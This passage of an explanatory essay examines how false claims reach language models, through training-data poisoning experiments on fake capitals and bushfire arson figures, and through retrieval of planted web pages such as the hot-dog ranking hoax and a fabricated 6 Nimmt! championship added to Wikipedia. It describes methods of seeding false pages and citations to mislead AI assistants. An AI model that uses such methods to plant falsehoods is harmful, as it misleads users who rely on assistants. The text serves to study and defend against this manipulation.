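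The study that kept the true sentences is closer to the Wikipedia case, because an edit to one article leaves other pages about Paris unchanged. In this study, correction brought the preference for the right capital to 98.8%, while accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The paper describes this as most of the decision coming back, but accuracy was already high before the correction, so there was little to recover. The corrected poisoned models did better than the controls in some comparisons and worse in others, and several controls also got worse at the game during the extra training, so the small loss may have nothing to do with the false capitals.

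The corrected models retained some trace of the falsehood. In these models, the right capital typically led the false one by about 5 units of log probability, compared with 13 to 17 in the controls. When prompted to treat the false capital as correct, the corrected models picked it on 125 of 165 boards and the controls on 72. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar residue in facts their model had apparently forgotten. Even when it failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's probability remained.

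The collapse in the replacement study comes from three runs of one small model, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Tian and Rizoiu had planned nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, including atomic numbers and postal abbreviations for US states. They dropped six because the models played too badly before the poisoning, and in two of the others the controls lost the ability to play during the extra training.

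All the experiments on capitals also started from finished models, and none gave a poisoned model a separate round of post-training. The closest was a single run that mixed false sentences about Spain with examples of following instructions. The model preferred Beijing in all five direct probes but led the rule to Madrid on all 150 boards.

### A real false claim: the bushfire arrests

Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that people had shared as fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) traces the number to a police statement about legal action against 183 people, some of whom had received only a caution. Police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Others had allegedly ignored a fire ban or dropped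 a lit cigarette or match.

The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100 passages based on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much smaller share than in the capital experiment. In each of three runs, the models answered 12 questions about the fires. Those trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. A small model had probably learned little about these police figures beforehand, which would make the claim easier to plant than a false capital.

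Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183. The others gave 13 or 133, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

The models also gave the number 183 less often as training continued, but the errors that depended on it persisted. Replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 in an early copy of the models to 3 in a late copy. Tian and Rizoiu then checked whether each reported number of people charged was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86. They also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, and no model ended up reporting 24, so the false posts account for only part of these errors.

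The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the arson story. Models trained on passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" made the false claim in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Models trained on passages that gave 183 but mentioned only charges never made the claim. One model trained on the correct number and the false wording reported that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson".

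## False pages read at the moment of answering

The models in the experiments on capitals learned the false claim by training on it. An assistant with web search can repeat a false claim within hours of its publication, without any change to the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the assistant sends a query to a search engine, and a program copies text from some of the results into the prompt. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the copied text. The model keeps none of that text afterwards, so the next user's question starts a new search.

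Models mostly follow a passage in the prompt. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4, questions on which Wikipedia contradicts itself. Without a passage, the models gave at least one of Wikipedia's two answers 38% to 60% of the time. With one of the two passages in the prompt, they gave that passage's answer 83% to 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to train a false claim into a model, but one page may be enough if the search engine returns it. The effect is probably shallower, since models give up claims from the prompt more easily than trained ones in an argument.

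### The hot-dog ranking

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their talent for eating hot dogs. He put himself first, ahead of several real colleagues who had given permission and a few invented ones, and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to the passage of his BBC report that Schneier on Security quotes, less than 24 hours later the ranking was being repeated by ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, did not repeat it. Some answers included a note that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line denying that it was satire, the assistants seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

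The page had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search trend data showed a flat line for the topic, so hardly anyone had ever searched for it.

Once the BBC had published Germain's report, assistants could find pages that called the ranking a hoax. A reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that described the article as deliberately fake. The answer also mentioned Schneier's own post, which was less than four hours old, so a correction can reach an assistant as quickly as a false claim.

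Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest, but an assistant still named Germain as the champion. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that the BBC report and several blog posts had strengthened his claim in the search results. The BBC report called the claim untrue, so if he is right, debunking a claim can also make it easier to find.

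Germain had posted another invented page about traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the host searched for the subject during the interview, Google's AI Overview presented two of the officers as real people. The hot-dog hoax had been in the news, but the officers had probably attracted much less attention, so a search would have found little to contradict the page.

Companies use the same weakness for profit. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it referred to a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. He also found health answers that relied on a fake study from the maker of a medical product.

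### The 6 Nimmt! championship

Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, used Wikipedia in a similar test, published in April 2026. He invented a world championship in 6 Nimmt!, a German card game from 1994, and claimed to have won it in Munich in January 2025. He had a language model write a press release about the victory and posted it on his own website. He then added a paragraph about the title to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only that website. When he asked several assistants with web search who the world champion was, they named him. He does not identify the assistants.

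By Stoner's account, the paragraph had been in the article since early 2025. Someone removed it within minutes of his post.

6 Nimmt! did have a world championship, although Stoner picked the game because he thought it had none, so no page would contradict him. In a press release, *Kartenspielfans aufgepasst! Die Vorrundenturniere für Wizard, Saboteur & Co. starten im März* (2024), the game's publisher, AMIGO, invites the German champion to world championships in Stuttgart that November. Some true information therefore existed, but it was scarce, and this press release was in German and concerned a different year.

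Users in the Hacker News thread *I won a championship that doesn't exist* asked AI assistants the question after Stoner's post appeared. One reported that Gemini named three champions since 2024, none of them Stoner. Another found that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned Stoner's post and warned of a possible hoax. Neither user says what the assistant had answered before the post.

Stoner's hoax also made one source look like two. A reader of the Wikipedia article saw a claim with a citation, and the cited website agreed with it, but Stoner had written both. To see why this matters, suppose that a page is ten times as likely to name someone as champion if he won as it is if he didn't. Two independent pages that name him then give

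odds that he won = odds before reading × 10 × 10.

If the second page only copies the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold. An assistant that counts pages without checking their sources is therefore far too confident. The hot-dog ranking began as a single page, and other sites later repeated it. Journalists unknowingly created a similar circle of sources about the toaster's supposed inventor.

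The same thread describes how, in 2024, the software developer Simon Willison named a humpback whale in a Californian harbour "Teresa T" in a blog entry and a video caption. Assistants with web search soon gave that as the whale's name, which is hard to call false because the whale had no other name. But when another user asked Google who had named the whale, the answer described the naming as a way to create a "championship that doesn't exist". Google's system had apparently confused the whale with the title of the thread, so retrieval can also produce errors that nobody planted.

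### When the pages disagree

A false page about the capital of France would face much more contrary evidence. Germain considers AI reliable for common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because a million sources agree. A search for the French capital returns many pages that name Paris, and the model has already learned the same answer in training.

*WikiContradict* tests what models do when the retrieved pages disagree. Hou and colleagues wrote 253 questions based on passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as contradictory, each with two passages that give different answers. Some contradictions are explicit. In one passage, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and in the other, two do. In about a third of the questions, the model has to reason to notice the contradiction. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the Lusitania, while the other gives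 only the number of people aboard, 1,959, and the number who died, 1,195.

An answer counted as correct only if it reported both versions and did not favour either. The researchers marked the answers to 48 questions by hand.

| Model | Correct, no warning | Correct, told that the passages may conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
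| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the models typically answered from one passage and ignored the other, so a user would not have learned that the passages disagreed. The warning helped mostly with explicit contradictions. After the warning, Llama 3 got 60% of those right, but only 17.6% of the contradictions that required reasoning.

The models were better at finding a contradiction when asked only whether one existed. GPT-4 found and explained about 88% of them. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 recognized this in only 44% of cases and made up a conflict in the rest. An assistant that constantly looked for contradictions might therefore raise many false alarms. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

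The benchmark also differs from the Berlin case because it treats both passages as equally credible, so a model loses marks if it relies on what it already knows. GPT-4 did this more than some of the other models, and Hou and colleagues call it "stubborn". If a page named Berlin as the capital of France, relying on prior knowledge would protect the user from the false answer.

Even well-known facts are not always safe, though. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which attributes the error to groups that post false stories to mislead AI systems. Trump is among the best-documented people, but an answer based on retrieval depends on the ratio of false to true statements in the handful of pages retrieved, not on the whole web. Almost nobody writes that Trump does not have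 rabies, so a search that mentions the disease could return mainly the false stories.

One site can also supply a large share of the answers on a subject that thousands of people write about. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes results from The Washington Post's tests of chatbots on questions about the American election. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a site that one man controls and builds with AI, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These figures don't show that the site's information was false, but they indicate how many answers a single error there could affect.

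### Retrieved or learned?

A false answer can look the same whether the model learned it in training or took it from a web page while answering. The simplest way to tell is to ask again with web search turned off. If the false answer disappears, it almost certainly came from a retrieved page. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be guessing, though it is very unlikely to produce Ron Stoner's name by chance.

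The cited sources can also help show whether an answer was retrieved or learned in training, although Germain warns that assistants sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information. Another check is to repeat the question after someone has corrected the false page. A retrieved answer should change once the search engine has an up-to-date copy, unless other sites still repeat the claim, while a learned one stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

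A recent Armenian case shows why these checks matter. In March 2026, fake videos showed two well-known rock singers criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and fact-checkers at the news outlet CivilNet exposed them. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that months later, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude still answered yes in 11 of 24 cases when asked whether internationally known artists had criticised him. Claude's example in Russian was Serj Tankian, who is neither of the two singers, and the fact-checkers found no such criticism by him. The answers alone don't show whether the models learned the story, retrieved it from a page, or made up a likely critic.

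Stoner claims that every leading model trained on a copy of Wikipedia with his edit will absorb the championship, and he calls the effect of such an edit "effectively permanent". His test doesn't establish this much, but the evidence supports part of it. If the paragraph really stood for more than a year, it was almost certainly in the Wikipedia dumps from that period, and it had very little true text to compete with.

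But a model doesn't learn everything in its training data. Stoner wrote one paragraph and one press release, while Wei and colleagues' models needed about 16 copies of an invented biography to complete its details reliably. Stoner also mentions the AI Security Institute's 250-document result, but that concerned a backdoor. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, have used Wikipedia dumps that were years old, which would not contain the edit. Since Stoner's post, the web has probably gained more pages that call the title a hoax than ever presented it as real.

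Stoner reports no test with search turned off, so his results are evidence about retrieval only. A fair test would ask his question without search, and compare models whose training data ends before 2025 with models whose data ends between the edit and its removal. If only the later models named him, they would have learned the title in training.

### Defences in retrieval

False pages can do more damage when an assistant acts on what it reads. Stoner gives the example of an agent (an assistant that can use other software) that looks up a supplier's policy and follows it. Whoever controls the policy page can influence what the agent does. Tian and Rizoiu's models rarely acted on a false capital unless they wrote it down first, but a retrieved page puts the falsehood into the prompt before the model starts to answer.

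Stoner proposes that assistants show users how independent the sources are, not just how many there are. Similar wording on two sites is one sign that they share an origin. One commenter in the Hacker News thread doubted that Stoner's proposal would help much, because readers rarely check citations in any medium. An assistant could check the sources' independence itself before answering, but that takes more searches and more time for every question.

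Stoner also recommends distrusting recent edits to little-read Wikipedia articles, especially when they cite a newly registered website. A rule based only on an edit's age would have stopped catching his own edit long before he revealed it. Comparing the edit's date with the cited website's registration date would work better, since both remain on record. He suggests a filter of this kind for training data as well. It would help there because, as Hou and colleagues note, builders of Wikipedia datasets usually strip out the tags editors use to mark doubtful passages.

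Google has relied on its spam rules. On 15 May 2026 it stated that these also cover AI-generated answers in its search engine, which was a clarification of the existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, links the change to the BBC's investigation, although Google maintains that it was already enforcing the policy. In June the company began an update to enforce its spam rules. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites research at Cornell Tech in which one planted comment could change what an AI system recommended. Spam rules are poorly suited to such attacks, because demoting a whole page over one comment would also hide the honest text on it.

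As with training data, checking for independent sources doesn't help with the village's founding date, but an assistant answering from the page can at least say that the date comes from a single source.
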